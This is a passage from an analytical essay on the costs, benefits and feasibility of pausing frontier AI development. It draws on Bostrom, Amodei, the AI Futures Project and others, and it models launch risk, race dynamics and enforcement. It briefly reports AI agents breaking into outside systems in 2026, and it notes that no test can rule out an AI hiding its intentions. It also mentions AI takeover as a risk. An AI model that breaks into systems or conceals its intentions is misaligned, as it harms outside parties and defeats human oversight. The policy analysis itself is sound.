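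How much people care about the distant future is uncertain. One participant in the discussion doubted that most people care strongly, pointing to falling birth rates, low savings and a political debate that mostly concerns the living. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. An opponent replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on people alive today and often leave large debts to later generations.

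Both sides have a point, but much of this evidence is about sacrifices for distant descendants. A person can decline to save for people in the year 2500 and still be horrified at the idea that nobody will exist then. The critic imagined asking politicians about a world where everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, and expected them to call it a catastrophe. If he is right, people value humanity's survival in a way that a calculation of life-years leaves out, though the example doesn't show how much.

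Matthew Barnett defended focusing on people now alive. If 10²³ possible future people each count as much as a living person, the interests of the living count for almost nothing, and he considers a moral theory with that result "ghastly". Those who would die waiting include the paper's readers and their parents. But Barnett also said that his case for faster AI depends largely on his belief that the risk is low. His argument is a reason to resist 78-year delays for small reductions in risk, but it doesn't justify launching at a risk of 20 or 30 percent, which is the recommendation in many entries of Bostrom's tables.

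### Consent to the risk

Even a correct calculation of people's interests would not show that anyone may act on it without their consent. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Haggstrom thinks is too much, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. Someone might instead say that people are confused about their real preferences and launch on their behalf, which Haggstrom considers paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to the kind that offers people very long lives at a high risk of killing everyone.

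Bostrom replied to a related comment that his surgery analogy leaves the final decision to the patient, who can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He thinks one can study the consequences of a launch date without first settling who should choose it. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question may be how people can influence it.

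Studying consequences first is reasonable, but what people consent to can change the launch date. If a majority refused any risk above 1 percent, the launch in the basic case would have to wait at least 37 years, almost exactly as long as the impersonal view recommends. Haggstrom expects most people to refuse even a 1 percent risk. In scenario 1, the launch risk would take 155 years to fall to 1 percent, about twice the impersonal optimum. A fixed limit on risk can thus make the delay too long on either moral view, because voters who set it may not consider how slowly the risk is falling or what happens in the meantime.

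A vote would also leave out young children and future generations, who cannot give informed consent. The majority could impose the risk on people who voted against it, though that is true of many public decisions. And if a launch needs consent because it may kill people, those who would die during a pause might object that the delay needs their consent too.

The answer depends partly on whether preventing a cure is as bad as causing a death. One commenter argued that a factory harms people when it gives them cancer, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure harms nobody. Barnett replied with the case of a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. He thinks a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medicine resembles the gunman, but he accepts that choosing not to pursue a cure is different. By his own distinction, a company that voluntarily delays its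 AI resembles the scientist more than the gunman.

If one death caused by a launch counts as much as ten deaths during a wait, the highest acceptable launch risk falls to about a tenth of what it was. In Bostrom's basic case, it drops from 19 percent to under 2 percent, and the best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 31. People who count only present lives can therefore reach nearly the same launch date as people who count all future generations, if they hold those who launch an AI to a stricter standard than those who delay it. A similar adjustment applies if a failed launch could be worse than death. Several commenters feared that the owners of a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome the models leave out.

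### When one pause can satisfy both views

The table shows how far apart the two views are when the launch risk today is 50 percent. Both use the same assumptions about safety work, the more realistic death rate for people now alive, and a background existential risk of 0.1 percent. The figures come from Bostrom's and Binder's formulas with those inputs.

| Safety progress | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity | Humanity's chance with the shorter wait | With the longer wait |
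|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the remaining risk each year | 5.4 years | 8.4 years | 98% | 99% |
| A tenth each year | 15 years | 38 years | 88% | 95% |
| A hundredth each year | 8 years | 170 years | 53% | 77% |
| Scenario 1 | Almost 6 years | 78 years | 79% | 88% |

When safety work is fast, the disagreement hardly matters. A pause of six or seven years would be close to ideal for both groups, and the remaining difference in humanity's chance of survival is about one percentage point. If AI systems could do most of the safety research, as some experiments described earlier suggest, both groups might accept the same pause of a year or two.

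In Scenario 1, everyone should agree to wait the first 16 months, when the launch risk falls from 50 to 26 percent, and with realistic death rates they should agree to wait most of the next five years as well. After that, they would disagree. People who want to live to see the launch would go ahead at a risk of about 20 percent, while people who care about all future generations would wait another seven decades to bring it below 5 percent. By then, only about 3 percent of those now alive would still be living. Bargaining might narrow the gap, for example if those who wanted a longer pause supported faster medical research in return.

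No short pause is acceptable on both views if safety work is slow from the start. If that work reduces the remaining risk by 1 percent a year, waiting eight years lowers it only from 50 to 46 percent, and waiting longer does present people more harm than good. Anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations would find a launch at 46 percent risk indefensible.

Better treatments for ageing would bring the two dates closer, because the views differ mainly in the yearly danger they count. If medicine without superintelligence lowered the death rate to 0.1 percent a year, a launch could add relatively little to the lives of people now alive. In the basic case, they would then want to wait about 50 years, longer than the 38 years that are best for humanity.

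## Who could pause, and for how long

The delays calculated so far range from a few months to more than a century, and all assume that a single decision-maker chooses the launch date. But several American and Chinese companies are building advanced AI at once, and a company that stops can wait only until the others catch up. Bostrom describes three ways a pause could happen. A leading company could stop on its own, a government could stop the companies it regulates, or several governments could agree to stop together. A wider pause could last longer, because fewer competitors would remain outside it, but more people would have to agree to it.

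### A company spends its lead

A company that reached AGI eight months before its closest rival could use that lead for safety work and still launch first. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and expires when a competitor catches up. The competitor might agree to stop too if the case for more safety work were very strong, but the pause would end as more companies reached the same level. He adds that it is unclear which company is ahead now, and that its lead is only a few months.

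Anthropic came closest to this kind of pause in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that its safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model in research that makes later models more capable.

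### Why six weeks shrink to a few days

Postponing the training run delays the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports a median delay of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The delay shrinks because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods, and the run that begins in January can use what they learned in November and December. That model should therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers in the weeks before the later one is ready.

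Even a complete stop at one company may delay dangerous AI only slightly. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system in 12 months and its closest rival in 13. If the front-runner stops all work for six weeks, the rival finishes first, and the dangerous system arrives only one month later. If only the rival stops, the system still arrives in 12 months.

The 14-day wait could matter more than a six-week delay. According to Lifland, applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait affects research directly and, unlike a single late training run, applies again to every new model, so the lost time accumulates.

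Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up much less of its research lead than that, although its next product will still arrive about six weeks late. The small delay also means few more people die waiting. If launching carries a 20 percent risk, waiting two or three days would be worthwhile for people now alive if the extra work cut that risk by about 0.004 percentage points. Six weeks of better security and alignment work on a frontier model could plausibly do that. The training delay is therefore a precaution that sacrifices little, but it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time.

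Anthropic may also influence its rivals by example. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. A pause might spread the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei says that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over safety, but concedes that it also speeds up the field.

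### How rivalry limits the pause

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects caution when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

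Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which means that the leader can afford a safety level of up to

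s = Δ / e

With complete enmity, the leader can be only as careful as its lead, Δ, allows. If Δ is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team instead values the other's success half as much as its own, the leader can be twice as careful, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can make its AI completely safe, because the second team would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one.

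More competitors make the race more dangerous, partly because they reduce the typical lead. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range, the average gap between the best two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities.

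In the model, safety is a single choice, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. Without a rival, the front-runner should wait until further delay does more harm than good. If a hostile rival would launch as soon as it could, the front-runner should stop waiting at the point where delay becomes harmful on balance or just before its lead runs out, whichever comes first. If the lead is shorter than the best delay, better estimates of safety progress or death rates no longer change the launch date.

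A friendlier rival might wait longer, but it has less reason to wait as the returns to delay diminish. In Bostrom's scenario 1, launching a newly available AGI carries a 50 percent risk, and safety work soon slows down. If the leader is eight months ahead, its risk has fallen to 31 percent by the time the rival reaches AGI, while the rival's is still 50 percent. By a new calculation, the rival would do better to let the leader launch if it valued the leader's success at least 73 percent as much as its own. Four months later, the leader's risk is 28 percent and the rival's is 35 percent, so the rival would have to value the leader's success 92 percent as much. The leader is still eight months ahead, but that lead now makes less difference to safety, which gives the rival more reason to launch first.

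Rival companies could slow down together, but Amodei warned in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. That month, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

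### A government slows its own companies

A government moratorium can stop domestic companies from overtaking one another, so its length depends on foreign rivals. Bostrom thinks it could last longer than a single company's pause, but he sees more ways for it to go wrong. A government could instead allow AGI once it met certain safety standards. He considers this better in theory but doubts that officials could define the standards precisely enough.

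In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for the United States. The group would start with the simplest and move to better but harder ones, choosing either the second or the third.

1. The government temporarily forbids companies to improve their frontier models, including those they use only internally, for example by making them spend all their computing power on customers. This is a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.
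2. Companies must spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. Companies may do AI research only with older models, under the nine-month rule described earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum.

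The second option includes a publication rule because auditors may find it hard to tell whether an experiment makes AI safer or more capable. If companies have to publish the results, a company that secretly worked on capabilities would be paying for research its competitors could use. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a requirement of about 5 percent.

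In August, the AI Futures Project considered the fourth option the best if done well, because it rewards safer designs as well as slower progress. But the assessments depend on judgment, so companies could press for favorable estimates, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. By December, the group preferred limits on computing power for now. Amodei would rather block a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability without matching improvements in safety, which amounts to a pause triggered by evidence.

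Two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), propose one such limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15 percent of that power could go to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

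Amodei's proposed legislation includes a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those assumptions favor a longer delay, since Amodei's wait applies only to significantly more capable models.

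A law to delay AI may take longer to pass than the delay it creates. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order a slowdown now with very little preparation, though some ways of doing so might need approval from Congress.

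### How much time the United States has

The table shows fairly similar estimates of the American lead over China. Dan Wang gives his estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), and Anthropic describes the lead it thinks the United States could secure by 2028.

| Estimate | Lead | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | At present |
| AI Futures Project | About a year | Time China would need if American development halted |
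| Amodei | Rarely more than 6–12 months | At present |
| Wang | 6–9 months | At present |
| Anthropic | 12–24 months | If the United States and its allies stop China from evading chip controls and copying American models |

The AI Futures Project's second figure is larger than its first because Chinese companies rely partly on American progress. They use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have less to copy and catch up more slowly. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should therefore ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown. They list smuggled chips, espionage and training materials bought from American firms as further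 sources of Chinese progress, but focus on distillation because it may matter a great deal and seems relatively easy to prevent.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so that hope depends on the size of the US lead. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could not wait two years without also slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it. Amodei proposes trying both, through export controls on chips and talks about safety. On Anthropic's estimate, better enforcement might lengthen the lead enough for a pause of one or two years, but only if the effort succeeded and the United States were willing to use up nearly all of the lead.

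Theft could shorten the lead suddenly. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a determined state. If China stole the weights of a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it, most of the American advantage would disappear. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could delay superhuman AI in the United States but leave the country with a larger lead once it was built.

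Measuring the lead in months may also understate how easily the United States could speed up again. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has nine times China's AI computing power, while Wang puts it at about seven times. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, extra computing power increasingly becomes extra researchers and experiments, so slowing down might not reduce the American advantage much.

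With nine times China's computing power, American companies could devote 15 percent of theirs to capabilities research and still have about 1.35 times as much for that research as China has for all purposes. If they could devote only 5 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's second option, they would have less than half of China's total. Several American companies would also split the 15 percent and might repeat one another's work, while China could combine its resources. Parrack considers that objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

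### Governments agree to stop together

The March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known request for a pause, called for a six-month halt at every laboratory. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The leading companies carried on, and no government intervened. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban had no end date and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, as well as strong public support.

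In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing AI research, but did not request a pause. One signatory commented that such measures would work only if countries adopted them together, and that implementing them badly could make things worse.

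Since then, according to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the two governments also use their talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and prepare ways to check compliance. Neither step commits anyone to stop, but a pause would be much harder to arrange without a channel for reporting dangers and agreed inspections.

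Bostrom describes a limited agreement that could follow from such talks. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous AI came within reach, neither could stop alone without falling behind. Both governments might then agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centers were idle. They could set the length of the pause by how much safety work remained, rather than by the size of one side's lead.

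Halting large training runs for a fixed period would still allow much of the research that reduced Anthropic's six-week delay to a few days. If both countries kept improving their algorithms, they could use the improvements as soon as training resumed. The agreement would therefore delay dangerous capabilities by less than its official length, though it would give safety researchers time with existing systems. To get the full delay, governments would also have to restrict research and smaller experiments, which are harder to inspect than large runs.

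As Bostrom describes it, the unlimited treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban avoids the problem of rivals catching up, provided every country with the necessary ability joins and obeys. It also requires far more control than a halt to the largest training runs, and its supporters would have to maintain that control for as long as the ban lasted.

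The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years and potentially decades of extra time, compared with at most a year or so from a slowdown in the United States alone. But the governments would have to agree on auditors and check each other's data centers. Each might have to switch off most of its AI chips if they hadn't prepared. With preparation, they could alter data centers so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones. People could then keep using AI during the pause, which would reduce the yearly losses from waiting.

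Lifland proposes that the United States pause before any agreement exists, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks fail and China is determined to race, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects the opening pause. Lifland's plan limits how much time the United States could lose if negotiations fail, but it uses some of the country's lead before anyone knows whether China will agree.

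### Comparing the proposals with the calculated delays

The main proposals differ in what they would stop as well as for how long.

| Proposal | What stops | When it starts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of one model | November 2026 | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | With each new frontier model | 14 days |
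| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at all frontier companies | With each significantly more capable model | 60–90 days at first |
| AI Futures Project's first option | All improvement of American frontier models | By the time AI automates coding | Until other rules are ready |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Capabilities research above 15% of computing power | January 2027 | No fixed end; about a year's delay |
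| The 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | At least six months |
| Bostrom's limited agreement | Large training runs in the United States and China | When dangerous AI is close | A fixed period |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI and research toward it worldwide | As soon as nations agree | Unlimited |

Whether the shorter pauses would be long enough depends mainly on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The next table applies several pause lengths to two cases used earlier, steady progress of 10 percent a year and scenario 1, both with a launch risk of 50 percent today. The figures for pauses of two years or less are new calculations that assume the whole pause goes to safety work before launch.

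| Length of pause | Launch risk with steady progress | Launch risk in scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 49% | 44% |
| 4 months | 48% | 35% |
| 8 months | 47% | 31% |
| 1 year | 45% | 28% |
| 2 years | 41% | 25% |
| Best for people now alive | 10%, after 15 years | 21%, after almost 6 years |
| Best for humanity | 0.9%, after 38 years | 5%, after 78 years |

If progress is steady, neither a company nor the United States alone can pause for nearly long enough. A one-year pause lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while the best delay for people now alive lowers it by 40. Only an international agreement could last that long, and people who gave full weight to future generations would want it to last decades longer.

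In scenario 1, even a company with a four-month lead could remove about 15 points of risk, over half of what a pause of almost six years would achieve. A year would achieve about three quarters. However, the company would have to save its lead until AGI arrived, because any months it used earlier would not be available for the burst of safety progress. In Gan's model, a national pause is useful earlier, once AI can do all of a company's coding, and the regulator can promise a delay of at most about a year without letting a rival overtake.

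A national pause could be worth more than its direct effect if it led to an international one. Suppose that progress is steady and that a one-year American pause has a one-in-four chance of producing an agreement to wait 15 years in total. With realistic death rates, a person now alive has a 50 percent chance of living until the launch and surviving it if the launch happens at once. The one-year pause alone raises this to about 55 percent, and the chance of an agreement raises it further to about 60 percent. Over half of the benefit then comes from the possibility of a longer pause, so governments' negotiations during the year would matter at least as much as the safety research.

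## How a pause could backfire or fail to end

The calculations so far assume that a pause only gives researchers more time, with development stopping on the chosen day and later resuming where it left off. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or even just the campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. Some are reasons for a shorter pause, others for a later start, and a few could make a pause worse than none. He considers them quite plausible but doesn't say how likely each is.

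### Pausing too early

If a pause starts long before AI is dangerous, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it matters. Likewise, if nobody heeds a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who called for it lose credibility.

How much this matters depends on how much better the later pause would be. In Bostrom's scenario 1, 16 months of work on a finished AGI cuts the launch risk from 50 to 26 percent. An extra year of safety work before AGI, at 5 percent progress, would lower the final risk only to about 25 percent. By a new calculation, if the later pause would otherwise be certain, the early one does more harm than good once it lowers the chance of the later one by about 6 percentage points. In Gan's model, a year's pause that starts when AI can do all of a company's coding cuts risk by 60 points, so it would be worthwhile even if it lowered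 the chance of a later pause by much more.

Supporters of a pause reply that the objection may have been right in 2023 but is unlikely to hold for a pause in 2026. They also doubt that the public will accept a pause only once, since the idea may gain support as people get used to it. Neither side has much evidence on this. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

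### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause in one place can push development to covert projects, less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states, all of which Bostrom mentions. An exemption for national security would shift work from civilian to military projects, where he expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that illegal laboratories would train models remotely on hardware in other countries. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join laboratories in places the pause didn't cover.

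An invented example shows how this affects the best length for a pause. A careful company faces a launch risk of 20 percent, which halves with each year of pause. A careless developer, with a launch risk of 40 percent, might launch first. If the chance of that during the first year is 10 percent, a one-year pause lowers the overall risk from 20 percent to 13 percent. A second year would lower the careful company's risk to 5 percent, but the overall risk would rise if the careless developer's chance of launching first exceeded about 23 percent over the two years. The pause may therefore have to end while safety work is still lowering the careful company's risk.

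Supporters answer that these are the effects of a failed pause, and that its failure would not make racing any safer. That is true, but a government has to choose among the pauses it can get, including imperfectly enforced ones. The American government has rejected a pause altogether over the same worry. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument works against a long pause by the United States alone, but it does not rule out one shorter than the American lead.

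### The power to enforce it

Bostrom also worries that enforcing a pause could push the future toward totalitarianism. The longer the pause lasts, the stronger the enforcement must be. At first, inspectors mainly have to watch a fairly small number of very large data centers. But as chips get cheaper and methods improve, smaller facilities can train dangerous AI. If the price of computation halved every 2.5 years and better methods halved the amount needed every year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $60,000 in ten years. In the extreme case, Bostrom writes, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

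Supporters point out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and think large data centers are currently no harder to control. This is a good answer for a pause of a few years, but a weak one for the 38 or 78 years that earlier calculations found best for humanity as a whole, because the authorities would eventually have to police research and ordinary computers.

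Permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. If enforcing a pause added a 0.4 percent chance of it each year, background existential risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. The best delay for humanity would then shorten to 23 years in the basic case and to about seven in scenario 1.

### Political reactions

Badly designed rules could slow safety work as well as capability work. Bostrom fears "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk. Belrose expected officials to require approval for safety research in case it made AI more capable. At a launch risk of 20 percent, people now alive lose about 0.6 percentage points from a year of waiting. If the year removes a tenth of the risk, they gain 2 points, which easily outweighs the loss. But if paperwork slowed safety work so much that the year removed only 3 percent of the risk, they would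 just break even.

Bostrom also suggests that talk of a pause could convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and intensify their competition for it. AI companies might unite defensively and sideline safety researchers, some campaigners might turn to violence, and a recession caused by the pause might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Supporters of a pause reply that polarization and industry resistance already exist, and that the world economy is far from depending on anything close to AGI. A pause that left existing products on the market would also do less economic damage than one that withdrew them.

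Doing nothing also carries political risks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, warns that a backlash against disruption from AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers. It recommends specifying in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. A government that had done this would be less likely to pause at the wrong time or ban the wrong things.

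### What piles up while development stops

During a pause, manufacturers can go on building chips and researchers can go on finding better methods. This creates an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Even a strict pause would leave some overhang. The AI Futures Project's simplest option would make companies spend all their computing power on customers, but companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on computing power, and concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow the discovery of new methods dramatically.

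Gan calculates how growing computing power affects the total danger when safety research teaches nobody anything, which looks like the worst case for a pause. Computing power doubles every six months whether or not companies pause, so a company that stops for 12 months at the start of Gan's 18-month period resumes with four times as much. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. The company therefore resumes at twice the speed at which it would have started without the pause, and it finishes only 5.2 months late.

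During the pause, the company spends 12 more months with its earliest, fairly safe AI, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Afterward it moves through the later stages faster, so each of the more dangerous systems exists for less time before the period ends. This subtracts 0.201. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent, even though nobody has learned anything.

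This works only if the pause starts early. Faster progress reduces the risk by about the same amount whenever the pause begins, but waiting becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8. Any later pause raises the risk, unless safety research achieves something after all.

The result also depends on the assumption that an advance of a given size is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang usually believe that faster advances are more dangerous, because developers have less time to test each model and correct the problems they find. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. The table compares Gan's assumption with one in which doubling the speed of an advance also doubles its danger. Apart from the first row and Gan's figures for a one-year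 pause, the figures are new calculations. They assume that the pause begins at the start of the period and that safety research produces no new knowledge.

| Length of pause | Time to finish after the pause | Final delay | Risk if speed doesn't matter | Risk if faster advances are more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months | 70% | 78% |
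| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 65% | 85% |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months | 59% | Nearly 100% |

A longer pause is safer in one column of the table and more dangerous in the other, so people who disagree only about the danger of speed can draw opposite conclusions. The last row stretches the assumptions too far to be a forecast, because chipmakers build for the demand they expect, and a five-year halt in training would probably reduce that demand. Belrose used a slower-growing measure, the computing power a given sum can buy, which had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, computing power would grow by a third during a one-year pause instead of quadrupling.

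If safety research works, catching up quickly after a pause loses some of the benefit, because researchers have less time with the later models. With Gan's one-year pause and extra safety research, the remaining risk is 15 percent if companies then return to their original pace, and 20 percent if they start the pause a few weeks later and afterward use their extra chips to catch up. But an overhang also reduces the deaths a pause causes. If launch comes five months late instead of a year late, about 0.3 percent of people now alive die during the delay instead of 0.75 percent.

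### The 2023 argument in hindsight

Overhang was one part of Belrose's case against the pause proposed in 2023. In her view, researchers make AI safe by testing each model, correcting what goes wrong and applying the lessons to the next. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. She compared this with the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no capable general models to study and, she argued, produced mostly unhelpful theory. A sudden jump in capabilities at the end of the pause would then have left them little time to correct mistakes. She attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such jumps.

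No government imposed a pause, so her predictions about illegal laboratories and emigrating researchers remain untested. Her claim that researchers needed stronger models has held up fairly well. Amodei now makes the same point about the models of 2023, and the automated safety research of 2026 relied on far more capable systems. Her confidence in alignment now looks less justified, given that AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems in 2026.

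Belrose also expected that without a pause, progress would stay gradual and developers could use each well-tested generation of AI to help align the next. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's 18-month example, most of the progress comes near the end. If that is roughly right, the sudden jump she feared could happen without a pause, and slowing it down would protect the testing and correction she wanted to preserve.

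### What brings a pause to an end

A pause can end on a date fixed in advance, when a rival catches up, or when someone decides that development may resume.

A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't adjust to what researchers learn during the pause. In scenario 1, a pause that expired after four months would permit a launch at a 35 percent risk, even though another year of work would lower the risk to 26 percent.

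A pause can end just as abruptly when other countries catch up. Belrose predicted that political pressure would then force governments to lift the pause quickly instead of easing it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that growing computing power puts a deadline on a pause even under an international agreement.

In Gan's example, two countries pause together when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waits until both have paused for a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because its stock of computing power has grown. Inspectors have to catch the breach within that time. On the payoffs Gan assumes, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But as the time available shrinks, keeping the chance that high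 requires more inspection, which eventually costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it would never be worth signing. Verified safety research by both countries would extend it to 25.5 months. These durations depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts, but they show a problem for the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The countries could slow the process by also limiting the growth of their chip stocks.

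Setting the end date in advance can also help deter cheating late in the pause. A country that needs six months to catch up with its rival can't get ahead by starting to cheat five months before both are due to resume.

Some proposals set no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would hold back development until it can proceed safely. One supporter of a pause thinks any realistic global pause would have to work this way, and would end when there was a worldwide consensus that AI was safe or that the remaining risk was worth taking.

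### How a short pause could become permanent

If resuming requires a decision, indecision prolongs the pause. Bostrom compares leaders in this position to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but balks each time the moment comes. At every launch date, they could choose a slightly later one. He adds that this could happen even if each decision were consistent, because those in charge would usually be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and a new generation with its own reasons for delay would later replace them.

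Workers whose jobs AI threatens and the agencies that enforce the pause may come to depend on it, which would give them good reason to defend it. Overhang would make the decision to lift the pause harder every year, since officials could see that doing so would release a larger jump in AI capabilities than before. And if the law required proof of safety, developers might never be able to supply it, because no test can yet rule out that an AI is hiding its intentions.

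Some temporary bans on other technologies have been lifted, while others have led to permanent ones. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed most of them after agreeing on safety rules the next year. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany's government announced a three-month suspension of its plan to extend the lives of nuclear plants. By the summer, parliament had voted to close all of them.

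Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than from practical judgments by officials. He considers a tightly enforced global ban the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work.

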